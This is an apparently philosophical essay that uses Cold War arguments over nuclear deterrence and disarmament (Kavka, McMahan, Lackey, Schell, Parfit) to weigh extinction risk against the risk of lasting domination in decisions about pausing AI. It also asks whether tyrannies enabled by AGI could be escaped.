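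We need to adjust the Cold War arguments before applying the formula to them, because the greater disaster in those arguments was nuclear war, which might not kill everyone. If the chance of war is 10% and one such war in ten would end humanity, then the chance of extinction is 1%. The remaining 9% is the chance of a terrible war with survivors, which has to be counted separately. So for the philosophers of the 1980s, the ratio that mattered was usually how bad domination would be compared with nuclear war.

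### Kavka's alternative

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that anyone could use the expected-value test for this choice. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he treats the decision between deterrence and disarmament as a problem of rational choice under uncertainty and finds difficulties with the two best-known rules. One is the principle of expected utility, which is the expected-value test with a general measure of how good or bad outcomes are. The other is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad.

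Calculating expected utility requires numbers, and nobody had reliable ones for a war between two nuclear powers, because no such war had ever happened. If we make the numbers up, the answer may depend on which ones we pick. For example, if the 10% in case 2 were really 6%, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and someone with a k of 0.7 would have to reverse their choice.

Maximin requires no probabilities, which makes it easy to use but also leads to bad choices. Suppose disarmament removed every chance of nuclear war but made domination certain, while deterrence carried a one-in-a-million chance of war. Maximin would still favor disarmament. If disarmament leaves some chance of nuclear war, as yielding leaves some chance of extinction in both invented cases, then the worst result is the same under either policy and maximin favors neither. Sinnott-Armstrong likewise objects that looking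 only at the worst and best cases ignores how likely they are.

Kavka wanted a rule that used as much of what people knew as possible. They might not know how likely war or domination was, or how bad either would be, but still be able to rank them. For example, they might be confident that war was the worse outcome, and that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. Kavka called this "two-dimensional uncertainty" because it involves both probabilities and values. In 1980 he proposed the disaster avoidance principle for choices between potential disasters under these conditions. Under this principle, one chooses the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence", whichever disaster that might be. He concluded that it favours deterrence.

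In case 2, the chance of some disaster is 12% if the government holds firm and 13% if it yields. Suppose the government doesn't know the figures in the table, only that some disaster is slightly less likely if it holds firm. Kavka's principle then favours holding firm in this case too. If the government knew the figures, the expected-value test would favour yielding unless k was above 0.9.

If the government holds firm instead of yielding, the chance of domination falls by ten percentage points, while the chance of extinction rises by nine and the chance of escaping both disasters rises by one. Under Kavka's principle, the choice depends only on the chance of escaping both, so the nine-point rise in extinction risk has no effect on it.

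The expected-value test gives the same ranking as Kavka's rule when k is 1, because the expected badness is then the total chance of disaster. Someone who follows his rule will therefore act as if domination were as bad as nuclear war, though Kavka did not think it was.

Kavka's rule still has some appeal for a person who knows only how the outcomes and their probabilities rank. That person cannot tell that nine points of probability have moved to extinction, and may reasonably want the best chance of an acceptable future. This is sensible if the two disasters are about equally bad, but less so as the gap between them grows.

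The principle is also very sensitive to where we draw the line between a disaster and something merely bad. Suppose the government in case 2 decides that Soviet rule since Stalin's death falls just short of a disaster. The chance of disaster is now 10% if it holds firm and 1% if it yields, so under the principle it should now yield rather than hold firm, even though its opinion of Soviet rule has changed only slightly.

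### McMahan's case for disarming

The philosopher Jeff McMahan reached the opposite conclusion. McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), sets out an argument in seven numbered steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for Americans and their allies, and for everyone else now alive.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent domination.
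3. Deterrence will very probably prevent domination, but it carries a significant chance of nuclear war, even within about thirty years.
4. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on non-nuclear defence, war would become less likely and domination more likely. The rise in the chance of domination would not be significantly greater than the fall in the chance of war.
5. The other bad effects of the change would not outweigh this benefit.
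6. A policy is superior if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and other bad effects do not tip the balance.
7. Disarmament with non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the existing policy of deterrence.

McMahan's most distinctive claim is about future generations, but he also makes an argument about people already alive. He thinks most of them would find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people in the Soviet bloc did. Anyone who preferred death could still choose it, but a nuclear war would give no choice to those who wanted to live. He also expects that any government formed after the war would be authoritarian, so the war wouldn't preserve Western freedoms even for the survivors.

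Step 6 is a cautious special case of the expected-value test. If the chance of domination rises by about as much as the chance of war falls, the threshold is close to 1, and any k clearly below 1 is enough to justify disarming. McMahan therefore doesn't need exact figures. In case 2, yielding lowers the risk of the greater disaster by nine points and raises the risk of the lesser one by ten, so step 6 supports yielding. In case 1, yielding lowers the first risk by 1.5 points and raises the second by 19, and these changes are too unequal for step 6 to show which policy is better.

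As McMahan recognised, whether the argument works therefore depends on which case the 1980s more closely resembled. If nuclear war was very unlikely under deterrence, disarmament could do little to reduce the risk. With a 2% chance of war, for example, it could reduce the risk by at most two percentage points. McMahan accepted that domination was also unlikely under deterrence, so disarmament could have increased that risk by much more.

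So McMahan had to show that deterrence was dangerous, and he gave five reasons. Missiles designed to destroy the other side's missiles tempt both sides to strike first. The arms race keeps producing technologies that make a crisis less stable. A false alarm could start a war, and false alarms were disturbingly common. Nuclear arsenals encourage other countries to build their own. Finally, two countries that threaten each other with annihilation fear and hate each other, which makes it harder to settle their differences.

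He also had to show that disarmament would not make domination much more likely. He admitted that the Soviet Union might try nuclear blackmail against a disarmed America. But he thought that the Americans would probably rearm and that other frightened countries might build their own weapons. If the blackmail succeeded anyway, the Soviet Union would have to govern a large country united against it.

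These are good reasons to think that the risks would move in the directions McMahan claimed, but they don't show how far. There could be five ways for a war to start whether the chance of war over thirty years is 2% or 20%. McMahan called the size of the increase in the risk of domination "a matter of speculation". If the Soviet Union made a few nuclear strikes to force an American surrender, he would count the dead as a cost of domination, because he used "nuclear war" to mean widespread destruction. This is reasonable, but it counts some nuclear risk as part of the lesser disaster and makes domination worse, so k has to rise.

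McMahan had two objections to Kavka's use of the disaster avoidance principle. The first was that the rankings Kavka relied on do not show which policy is more likely to avoid disaster. Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. McMahan doubted this, and pointed out that even if it were true, Kavka would also need to assume that war after disarmament was at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

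In Case 2, the four risks, from most to least likely, are domination after yielding (12%), extinction after holding firm (10%), domination after holding firm (2%) and extinction after yielding (1%). If the risk of domination after holding firm were 5% instead, the order would stay the same, but the total for holding firm would rise from 12% to 15%, against 13% for yielding. Kavka's principle would then recommend yielding, but someone who knew only the order of the four risks could not tell the two situations apart.

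Kavka might reply that we can judge directly which policy makes disaster more likely, without first ranking the separate risks. Sometimes we can, but that judgement needs its own support, and it is very close to what the two sides of the deterrence debate disagreed about.

McMahan's second objection used Kavka's concession that if nuclear war was likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster altogether was "a rather forlorn hope", and it mattered much more to limit how bad the disaster would be. Kavka thought the probability of war was low, while McMahan thought it was significant. McMahan conceded in turn that if disarmament would make domination almost certain, it might be rational to keep the deterrent even where step 6 favoured disarming. After these concessions, much of their disagreement over rules was about how dangerous the world was.

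Kavka and McMahan also compared different policies. Kavka asked whether minimum deterrence, which would keep only a small arsenal to deter nuclear attack, was better than disarmament. He thought the existing policies of both superpowers were far worse than minimum deterrence. McMahan compared disarmament with the existing policy, and said minimum deterrence might be better than both. Someone could accept both conclusions and rank minimum deterrence first, disarmament second and the existing policy last. McMahan recommended minimum deterrence as a first step, because the Soviet Union's response to it would be evidence of how it would respond to full disarmament.

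### Lackey's factor of fifteen

In his 1982 article "Missiles and Morals", Lackey compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, fought between two nuclear powers, with the most likely one after American disarmament, a one-sided Soviet attack. As he summarises the argument in *Immoral Risks*, the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives are what mainly matters, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack after disarmament. Lackey did not believe it was, so he concluded that deterrence failed on utilitarian grounds.

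The factor of fifteen is very hard to meet. If the chance of a two-sided war is 2%, deterrence saves lives on average only when disarmament would bring more than a 30% chance of attack. If the chance of a two-sided war is above about 6.7%, deterrence cannot save lives on average, because even an attack that was certain to happen would kill fewer people than deterrence would on average.

This argument has an advantage over McMahan's. It allows for the possibility that the Soviet Union would attack a disarmed country, and it weighs deaths against deaths, so no one has to decide how many lives freedom is worth. But because it counts only deaths, it leaves out domination. An enemy that won by nuclear blackmail without firing a missile would add nothing to the death toll. Lackey knew that this worried many people, and he considered blackmail separately in his longer writings on the subject.

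We can add domination to his calculation. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of two-sided war, and disarmament carries a 10% chance of one-sided attack. If we count only deaths, disarmament is much better, because the chance of attack would have to exceed 30% for deterrence to be better. Now suppose disarmament also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of domination without an attack. Deterrence is then better if such domination would be worse than a one-sided nuclear attack. That belief is not absurd if the tyranny would last for generations, but it is harder to defend if the tyranny would collapse after twenty years.

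The political theorist Russell Hardin and Kavka both replied to Lackey in the summer of 1983, in the journal that had published his article. Kavka's reply was titled "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament". Lackey responded to both in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). His argument is most vulnerable to challenge over the probability of an attack on a disarmed country. If such an attack was nearly certain, as some people told Kenny, deterrence would pass even Lackey's test as long as the chance of a two-sided war was below 6.7%.

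In his 1987 book, Kavka gives a reason not to assume that this probability is low. He agrees that the nuclear powers of his day were strongly inclined to be cautious, but argues that deterrence must also work against later leaders who are willing to take risks. The Western democracies were slow to recognise the threat from Hitler, and a similar delay in a nuclear world could be catastrophic. Kavka uses this argument against weaker forms of deterrence, and it applies more strongly to having no deterrent at all.

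Yet a reckless leader is dangerous under deterrence too. If such a leader would raise the chance of a one-sided attack on a disarmed America by ten percentage points, but the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence by only one, then given Lackey's factor of fifteen, the one-point increase is still worse. The possibility of another Hitler therefore supports deterrence only if deterrence would be very good at restraining him.

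Lackey wrote in his review of Kenny that he had always thought it better to argue at length that a probability estimate is false than to say that nobody knows the probabilities. This seems right, because governments choose policies whether or not anyone knows them, and critics can at least correct an explicit estimate.

### Disputed probabilities and AI

AI clearly meets one of Kavka's conditions, since nobody has reliable figures for how likely extinction or domination is under a given policy. It does not meet the other, which is confidence about how these probabilities rank. People disagree about how much an American pause would reduce the chance of extinction and how much it would increase the chance of domination. Someone who cannot say which policy has the lower total chance of disaster cannot apply the disaster avoidance principle. Kavka also concedes that people who think catastrophe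 is likely whatever we do should not apply it.

Disasters are also harder to distinguish from lesser evils in the case of AI. Nuclear war and Soviet rule were fairly distinct outcomes. AI might leave people comfortable but with little influence, or put a few people in charge of everyone else. What Kavka's principle recommends could depend on whether such futures count as disasters.

Rules that give priority to avoiding catastrophe are also hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, illustrates this difficulty by proving impossibility results for two plausible ways of turning precaution into a decision rule. The difficulty matters less in a choice between two nuclear policies than it does for AI, where delay could also make people wait longer for new medicines.

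McMahan's step 6 is more useful because people can apply it without agreeing on the overall level of risk. They only need to compare two changes in probability roughly. If a measure would reduce the chance of extinction by about as much as it would increase the chance of domination, anyone who thinks domination is clearly less bad should support the measure, other things being equal. But many disputed measures don't involve roughly equal changes, and people can't use step 6 to decide on those.

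The expected-value test is the best of these rules for AI if people use it to find out what they disagree about. The invented pause from the start of this discussion would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 6% and raise the chance of domination from 5% to 15%, so the test favors it if domination is less than 4/10, or 0.4, times as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks a rival's AI would be almost as dangerous might say that the pause removes only one point of extinction risk, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. Someone who doubts, like Bauschard, that a rival's lead in AI would bring domination might say that the pause adds only two points of domination risk, which raises the threshold to 2. If both thought domination 0.3 times as bad as extinction, they would still disagree about the pause because they estimate the risks differently, and arguing about the value of freedom would not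 resolve that.

If we find both views equally plausible, we should average the changes in risk. On average, the pause removes 2.5 points of extinction risk and adds six points of domination risk, so the correct threshold is about 0.42. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives 1.05, which would wrongly lead anyone with a k between 0.42 and 1.05 to choose the pause over pressing ahead.

People who cannot agree how much weight each view deserves can still check whether a policy is better than the alternatives on every view they take seriously. They can also look for a different policy, as Kavka and McMahan did with minimum deterrence. For example, an agreement that slowed both sides equally might remove much of the same extinction risk while adding much less risk of foreign domination.

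The expected-value test has critics even when the numbers are reliable. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, argue that formal utility maximisation can lead to policies that fail to prevent catastrophes even when prevention would be relatively cheap. Sinnott-Armstrong considers every principle philosophers have proposed for such choices controversial. He thinks nuclear deterrence may be a dilemma with no solution, in which each option is somewhat wrong and neither is objectively more wrong. The same could be true of AI, but a government would still have to choose among its options, which include carrying on as before.

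The test is least reliable when k is very small. Suppose domination is only a thousandth as bad as extinction. A pause that raised the chance of domination by ten percentage points would then be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. No forecaster can tell whether a pause would have an effect that small, or even whether it would make extinction slightly more or less likely. Since the choice would depend on that effect, it matters a great deal whether extinction really is that much worse.

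## Why might extinction be worse than life under domination?

Even if humanity survives for a very long time, billions of people will die, many of them painfully and too young. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that extinction seems to differ in leaving no survivors. Domination may be only a tiny fraction as bad as extinction if that difference matters enormously, or about as bad if it hardly matters.

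### The last one per cent

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe with survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The first war would have left nearly fifty million survivors at the time, and if they could rebuild, almost all of history might still lie ahead. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

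Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. The first, classical utilitarians, care about the total amount of happiness, most of which would lie in the future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who belonged to this group, thought the destruction of mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world community, and they expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries.

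These two groups agree about the wars but may disagree about domination. A permanent tyranny that kept its subjects healthy and cheerful would preserve most of the happiness, so a utilitarian might count it as a fairly small loss. For someone who cares about justice, it would rule out the just world community. It is harder to judge how the arts and sciences would fare under domination. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Shostakovich wrote his symphonies there, but the state also suppressed genetics for years.

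### A second death

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell separated the loss of the future from the deaths of the living by imagining two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone and does no other harm. Nobody dies sooner, but the species ends when the last of them dies. Schell called the death of the species a "second death".

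Schell took his account of what extinction would destroy from Hannah Arendt, who wrote of a "common world" of institutions, cities, art and science that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die. This world survives individual deaths but would not survive extinction. Domination would damage it without ending it, at least if future tyrants were no more thorough than past ones. Schell observed that even the most extreme totalitarian governments had never wholly shaped their people's lives. Alexander Solzhenitsyn, for example, grew up in the Soviet Union but drew much of his spiritual sustenance from earlier centuries of Russian life.

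Schell thought it absurd to sacrifice the species for liberty, because liberty is one of the things the species makes possible. It would be like burning down a house to redecorate the living room. But people accept a small risk of burning their houses down whenever they cook, and, as with Jaspers's argument, risking the species is different from sacrificing it.

Schell also did not think that preventing extinction justifies every measure. He warned that governments would use human survival to excuse repression, as they already used national security, and he accused both superpowers of doing this during the détente of the 1970s. But he thought this a much smaller danger than extinction, because every political system changes and declines, "whereas extinction is eternal".

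Schell was also puzzled that extinction "doesn't seem to happen to anybody". The dead do not miss later generations, and people who never exist do not miss their lives. His answer was that the living suffer extinction in advance, because the threat affects everything they do. This can't be the whole answer, because he complained in the same book that people had largely ignored the threat for 36 years, and a catastrophe that nobody expected would not affect anyone in advance.

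### People who would never be born

McMahan shared Schell's conviction but thought his explanation relied on controversial, undefended assumptions. He began with the opposing argument that concern for the interests of possible people gives us no reason to create them, since people who never exist lose nothing, but does give us a reason to spare them tyranny if they are going to exist. In January 1983 David Watt wrote in *The Times* that people who think the risks of deterrence worth taking for themselves need not hesitate to take them for their descendants.

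McMahan replied with a point of Parfit's, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. If the Soviet Union took over the world, people would meet different partners and have children at different times. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, so it is a different child. Eventually, nobody alive would have existed if the West had stayed free, so these people could not say that Soviet rule had harmed them, as long as their lives were worth living. Parfit wanted, if possible, to hide this point from officials deciding whether to expand nuclear power. He thought they would be more likely to decide well if they falsely believed that a risky policy would be worse for the people it eventually killed.

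Our reason to spare later generations from domination must be mostly impersonal. The world is better if the people in it, whoever they are, live well. McMahan argued that, from this point of view, it is surely more important that people with lives worth living exist than that they escape Soviet rule, which he did not expect to last forever.

That "surely" needs an argument, because someone can want future people to live as well as possible without wanting there to be more of them. If average quality of life is what matters, for example, a long future of below-average lives would make things worse. The non-identity problem also doesn't apply to people who are already alive when domination begins. And Parfit argued in a later talk that an act that greatly lowers future people's quality of life is just as bad if it also changes who those people are, though he admitted that not everyone agreed.

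McMahan therefore tried to show that we have a moral reason to create people with good lives. Almost everyone agrees that, other things being equal, it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than none. He thought the best explanation is that creating such a person harms them. If so, creating someone with a life worth living must benefit them. Since we have a moral reason to benefit people, we have a moral reason to create people who would live well. Extinction would deny this benefit to an enormous number of people.

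One could object that we must avoid harming people but have no reason to benefit them. McMahan replied that this would make it acceptable to let the quality of life collapse, even if we could easily prevent it, as long as people lost happiness without suffering.

A more plausible objection relies on what he called the "Complainant Requirement", the principle that an act cannot be wrong unless it is bad or worse for somebody. The miserable person has a complaint once he exists, but a happy person who is never created has none. McMahan answered this with another of Parfit's examples. One policy gives people living now a small benefit but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future, though people's lives would still be worth living. The alternative gives up the benefit and keeps the quality of life high indefinitely. The short-sighted policy is clearly wrong, but it is worse for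 nobody because it changes who is born, so the Complainant Requirement would allow it.

This is a strong objection to the Complainant Requirement, but it doesn't prove that we have reason to create happy people. In the example, there will be people in the distant future whichever policy we choose. We can explain why the short-sighted policy is wrong by saying that, if there are going to be people, it is better for them to be better off. This principle counts against domination, under which future people would live worse than free people would have lived, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no future people to compare.

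McMahan thought the number of missing lives was only part of what makes extinction especially bad. Suppose humanity could settle a second planet and so double the number of people who will ever live. Failing to settle it would prevent about as many lives as extinction would, yet almost nobody thinks it would be as bad. McMahan explained the difference by two other losses. Much of what we do would lose its meaning if we knew we were the last generation, because we rely on our successors to finish our projects and remember us. Human culture would also stop developing, which he thought bad in itself. A tyrant who banned people's projects or stopped their culture from developing could cause some of the same losses.

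If more good lives always make the world better, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone lives very well. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and admitted in 1984 that he had not found a theory that avoided it and solved the non-identity problem. McMahan suggested treating quality and quantity as separate values, with quality generally mattering more. On his view, the lower the quality of life, the more extra lives it takes to make up for a further drop, and below a certain point no number is enough. This makes domination worse than it is on the total view, because no number of subjects living badly could make up for the loss of quality. But he thought extra lives worth living still had some value below that point, so domination would presumably remain better than extinction.

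### If missing people do not count

A person-affecting theorist can resist this argument in two ways. They can deny that existence benefits anyone, but then they need another explanation of why it is wrong to create a miserable person. Or they can keep the Complainant Requirement and accept that the short-sighted policy is not wrong. Either way, the missing generations no longer count against extinction.

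Extinction is still very bad on a person-affecting view, because more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. To find k, we compare this loss with what the same people would lose under domination. Suppose they have 40 good years left on average, and domination would make each year worth only 70% as much. The average person would then lose the equivalent of 12 good years under domination and 40 under extinction, so k would be 12/40, or 0.3.

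If everyone became sterile, as in Schell's example, nobody would die early. People would miss out on children they had wanted, leave projects unfinished, and feel that much of life had lost its point. Living under domination could easily be worse than that.

Some philosophers think extinction would also be bad for reasons other than the deaths or the lost happiness of people who would never be born. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped while some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Our species is about 300,000 years old but took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, and most of its scientific discoveries are very recent. Science is Knutzen's main example of an endeavour worth finishing. Ending hunger is more urgent, but it is something we ought to do if the species continues,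 not a reason to keep the species going.

Knutzen contrasts this explanation with a more conservative one from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who says that people want the things they value to last. The two explanations can lead to different conclusions about domination. If the rulers preserved every old custom and allowed nothing new, much of what people value would survive, but the unfinished business would remain.

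### When no future might be better

So far we have assumed that the future would be good. In a 2011 book, Parfit asked whether the good in the future would outweigh the suffering. He leaned towards yes, but wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen comments that "might" falls far short of "will".

Others are more pessimistic. Mogensen cites David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, or any conscious life at all. Todd May argues that people torment so many animals, and are so likely to continue, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Paul Taylor wrote that the rest of the living world would probably greet our disappearance with a hearty "Good riddance!"

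People who hold such views can still oppose a catastrophe that kills everyone, because of the harm to its victims. But k is of little use to them, because it compares how much worse domination and extinction are than a free future. If even a free future would be worse than none, the world after extinction would be better than a free one. For someone who shares May's concern, how any new rulers would treat animals matters most.

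One can reject this general pessimism and still think that some tyrannies would be worse than extinction. By McMahan's own argument, creating a person whose life is worse than no life harms that person. If a tyranny made nearly every life like that, each new generation would add to the harm.

### What follows for k

On the total view, k is the share of the future's value that domination would destroy. Suppose that domination lasts as long as humanity would have lasted in freedom, that the number of people is the same, and that a year of life under it is worth a fraction w of a free year. Then

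k = 1 − w

If people's lives under domination are nine-tenths as good as free ones, k is 0.1, and if they are only a tenth as good, k is 0.9. If their lives are worse than not existing, w is negative and k is above 1. The size of the population also matters. If the rulers kept only a tenth as many people alive, k would be at least 0.9 however well those people lived.

| View | People live well (w = 0.9) | People live poorly (w = 0.1) | Lives are worse than none |
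|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.1 | 0.9 | Above 1 |
| McMahan's sketch | Somewhat above 0.1 | Between 0.9 and 1 | Above 1 |
| Person-affecting view | 0.1 | 0.9 | Above 1, and rising with each generation |
| Art, science and justice matter most | Low if progress continues, near 1 if it stops | The same | The same |
| Even a free future is worse than none | Not useful | Not useful | Not useful |

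The total and person-affecting views give the same figures in the first two columns, although the total view counts every future generation and the person-affecting view counts only people now alive. Counting future generations makes extinction and permanent domination worse in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. The two views differ sharply when life under domination is worse than no life. Suppose w is −0.5, so that each year under domination is half as bad as a free year is good. On the total view, k is 1.5. On the person-affecting view, extinction still deprives each living person of forty good years, but domination adds eighty bad years for each person in every later generation. If the generations are equally large, each one adds as great a loss as extinction, so k would be above 100 after a hundred generations.

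Some people hold an intermediate view, that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, but that any future people should be as well off as possible. Knutzen, following John Broome, calls the first claim the intuition of neutrality. On this view, a free future and a dominated future in which life is worth living are each neither better nor worse than an empty one, yet the free future is better than the dominated one. These judgements would contradict each other if "neither better nor worse" meant "equally good". They are consistent only if some futures cannot be ranked precisely, in which case k has no exact value.

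The total view gives a very small k only when domination ends. If people lived poorly under it for 200 years and then lived freely for the rest of a billion years, k would be less than one five-millionth. But 200 years of domination would outlast everyone already alive, so a person-affecting theorist would still put k at 0.9.

Even on the total view, the argument depends on humanity being likely to have such a long future. If every century carried a one-in-ten chance of extinction from other causes, we could expect only about ten more centuries, and the same 200 years of domination would give a k of about 0.18. Mogensen reports Toby Ord's argument that today's level of risk will probably last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or succumb to it. If humanity does reduce it, the future could be very long. On the total view, the most important fact about a tyranny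 would then be whether it would ever end, and Schell thought every political system must end.

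## Could people recover from losing control?

People who preferred Soviet rule to nuclear war usually expected it to end one day. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, argued that even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies said, later generations could still improve it, as people had in time reformed or swept away the many dreadful tyrannies of the past. He thought the same argument should persuade a Stalinist who dreaded an anti-Communist victory, since neither side could build anything on "a world of corpses".

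McMahan relied on the same expectation in half a sentence, without giving a reason. Elsewhere in his essay he doubted that the Soviet Union could subdue the whole world at once or keep control of a hostile America, and a government that can barely control a continent will probably lose it eventually.

Russell's evidence came from history, so it covers rulers who grew old, depended on their generals and had neighbours. We can learn little from it about rulers without those weaknesses.

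### What an end is worth

Suppose that humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it, all equally valuable if people are free, and that domination removes 60% of the value of every year it lasts. If people regain their freedom after a century, then

k = 0.6 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.006

If they never regain it, k is 0.6, a hundred times as much.

That difference can reverse a decision. In the first invented example of the expected-value test, yielding cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 0.5% but raised the chance of domination from 1% to 20%, so yielding was better only if k was below about 0.08.

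| Domination lasts | k | Expected badness of holding firm | Expected badness of yielding | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Yield |
| 1,000 years | 0.06 | 2.1 | 1.7 | Yield |
| 2,000 years | 0.12 | 2.1 | 2.9 | Hold firm |
| For ever | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | Hold firm |

The two policies break even when domination lasts about 1,300 years. No totalitarian state has yet lasted a tenth as long.

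By this measure, how long the rulers last can matter more than how harsh they are. A century that destroyed all the value in people's lives would give a k of only 0.01, while a milder domination that permanently took away a tenth of each year's value would give 0.1, which is enough to favour holding firm.

The example assumes that people who regain their freedom lose nothing further. A civilisation can recover without rebuilding today's institutions, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, but what it builds instead might be worse. If a century of tyranny left every later year 10% less valuable, k would be about 0.1 instead of 0.006, because the lasting damage would count for far more than the tyranny itself. Holding firm would then again be the better policy.

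### A world with no outside

McCarthy thought that people living under Communism could at least go on agitating. Hook gave three reasons to expect little from that. The resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or hostile to him. Communist dictatorships organised underground movements themselves in order to destroy them. And a government that alone had nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over the entire resistance or be destroyed.

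Hook added that the disarmers would have no answer to this ultimatum. If they had given up their weapons because nothing was worth a nuclear attack, they would have the same reason to tell the resisters to surrender and save the women and children.

This works against someone who would submit to any nuclear threat, but not against someone who submitted only to avoid extinction. Destroying one city would be horrific but would not end humanity, so that person could consistently accept Soviet rule and still refuse the ultimatum. A ruler would also have to be willing to destroy his own cities, and he could not do it often without ruining what he had won.

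In *The Question of German Guilt*, a set of lectures from 1945, Jaspers (1947) had already described a more general danger, that of a dictatorship like Hitler's taking over America and the rest of the English-speaking world from within. Foreign armies had freed Germany, and Jaspers believed nothing else could have, because no people could overthrow an established dictatorship from inside. If the English-speaking countries fell too, there would "no longer be an outside, nor a liberation".

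Jaspers granted that man cannot be enslaved for ever, but he found this a very distant comfort, like Plato's remark that in infinite time everything possible will happen somewhere. He and Russell could therefore agree that every tyranny ends and still disagree about whether to submit to one. In the example above, if the tyranny ended 5,000 years from now, k would only halve.

The same lectures show that the existence of countries outside a tyranny's control is not enough to end it. In May 1933 Jaspers and a friend hoped that the Western powers would act quickly against Hitler. Instead, the Vatican signed a treaty with him, Britain agreed a naval pact, and other countries sent teams to the Berlin Olympics. Liberation came only after twelve years and a world war. A war to liberate people from a tyranny with nuclear weapons would bring back the risk they had submitted to avoid, so foreigners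 would have to help mainly by surviving and setting an example.

### What the Soviet collapse shows

The Soviet Union fell in 1991 without a foreign invasion, so Jaspers was wrong to think that dictatorships never fall from within. Soviet leaders had thousands of nuclear warheads, but they issued no ultimatum like Hook's and did not threaten to destroy Gdańsk for harbouring the Solidarity movement. Russell's prediction was more accurate. The state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death in 1953, and Communist rule ended 38 years later.

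But the Soviet Union never ruled the whole world. *The totalitarian threat*, by the American economist Bryan Caplan (2008), considers whether a worldwide dictatorship could last. In extracts on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not survive very long, and says the deep question is whether this was "inherent or accidental".

Caplan thinks free countries had much to do with the Soviet collapse in 1991. Party members could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A Soviet government that ruled the whole world would not have faced that comparison, so the collapse is weak evidence of what would have followed a worldwide Soviet victory.

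Recovery also depended on who was in charge. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, reader John Alcorn summarises Caplan's view that totalitarian governments could last much longer, perhaps indefinitely, if later leaders were as ruthless as the founders. Later Soviet leaders, ending with Gorbachev, were less ruthless. China's leaders were still ruthless enough in 1989 to send the army against protesters in Beijing. Life in China is far better than it was under Mao, but people there still cannot remove their government.

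Alcorn asks why successors lose their nerve so often. Part of Caplan's reply, also on Econlib, is that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", so prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. If that is right, the softening of the Soviet Union was no accident, and Russell had good reason to expect later generations to do better, but only once the founders had died.

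Alcorn recalls Caplan's argument that war helps dictators justify repression at home, and a world dictator would have no foreign enemy to fight. He could still invent enemies, as Stalin did, so he would probably lose less than his subjects, who would have no free country to compare with their own.

### Which ways out would AI close?

Tyrannies have ended because the ruler died, soldiers and officials changed sides, subjects rebelled, foreigners won a war or the economy failed. Often several of these happened together. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could prevent most of these from ending a regime. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

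In Caplan's account, succession is a totalitarian state's weak point. The state needs heirs who believe in it, but while it has free rivals it must also let those heirs learn from abroad, or it will fall dangerously behind. With AI, a ruler might not need heirs. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI systems do not die, so they could keep an oppressive regime unchanged for millennia. Better medicine might also keep the ruler alive, and then Caplan's bleak period would never end.

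There is some evidence that death matters less than this suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power before they can die of old age. But the more worrying dictators are those like Stalin and Mao, who both ruled until they died. Life in the Soviet Union and China became much less terrible after their deaths.

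Defection is probably the most important way people could regain control, because revolts usually succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot. If loyal AI systems commanded the army, gathered intelligence and ran the power stations, a mutiny or a general strike would achieve little. Rebels would have to defeat the regime's forces outright, and a regime that could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked would be much stronger than the rebels.

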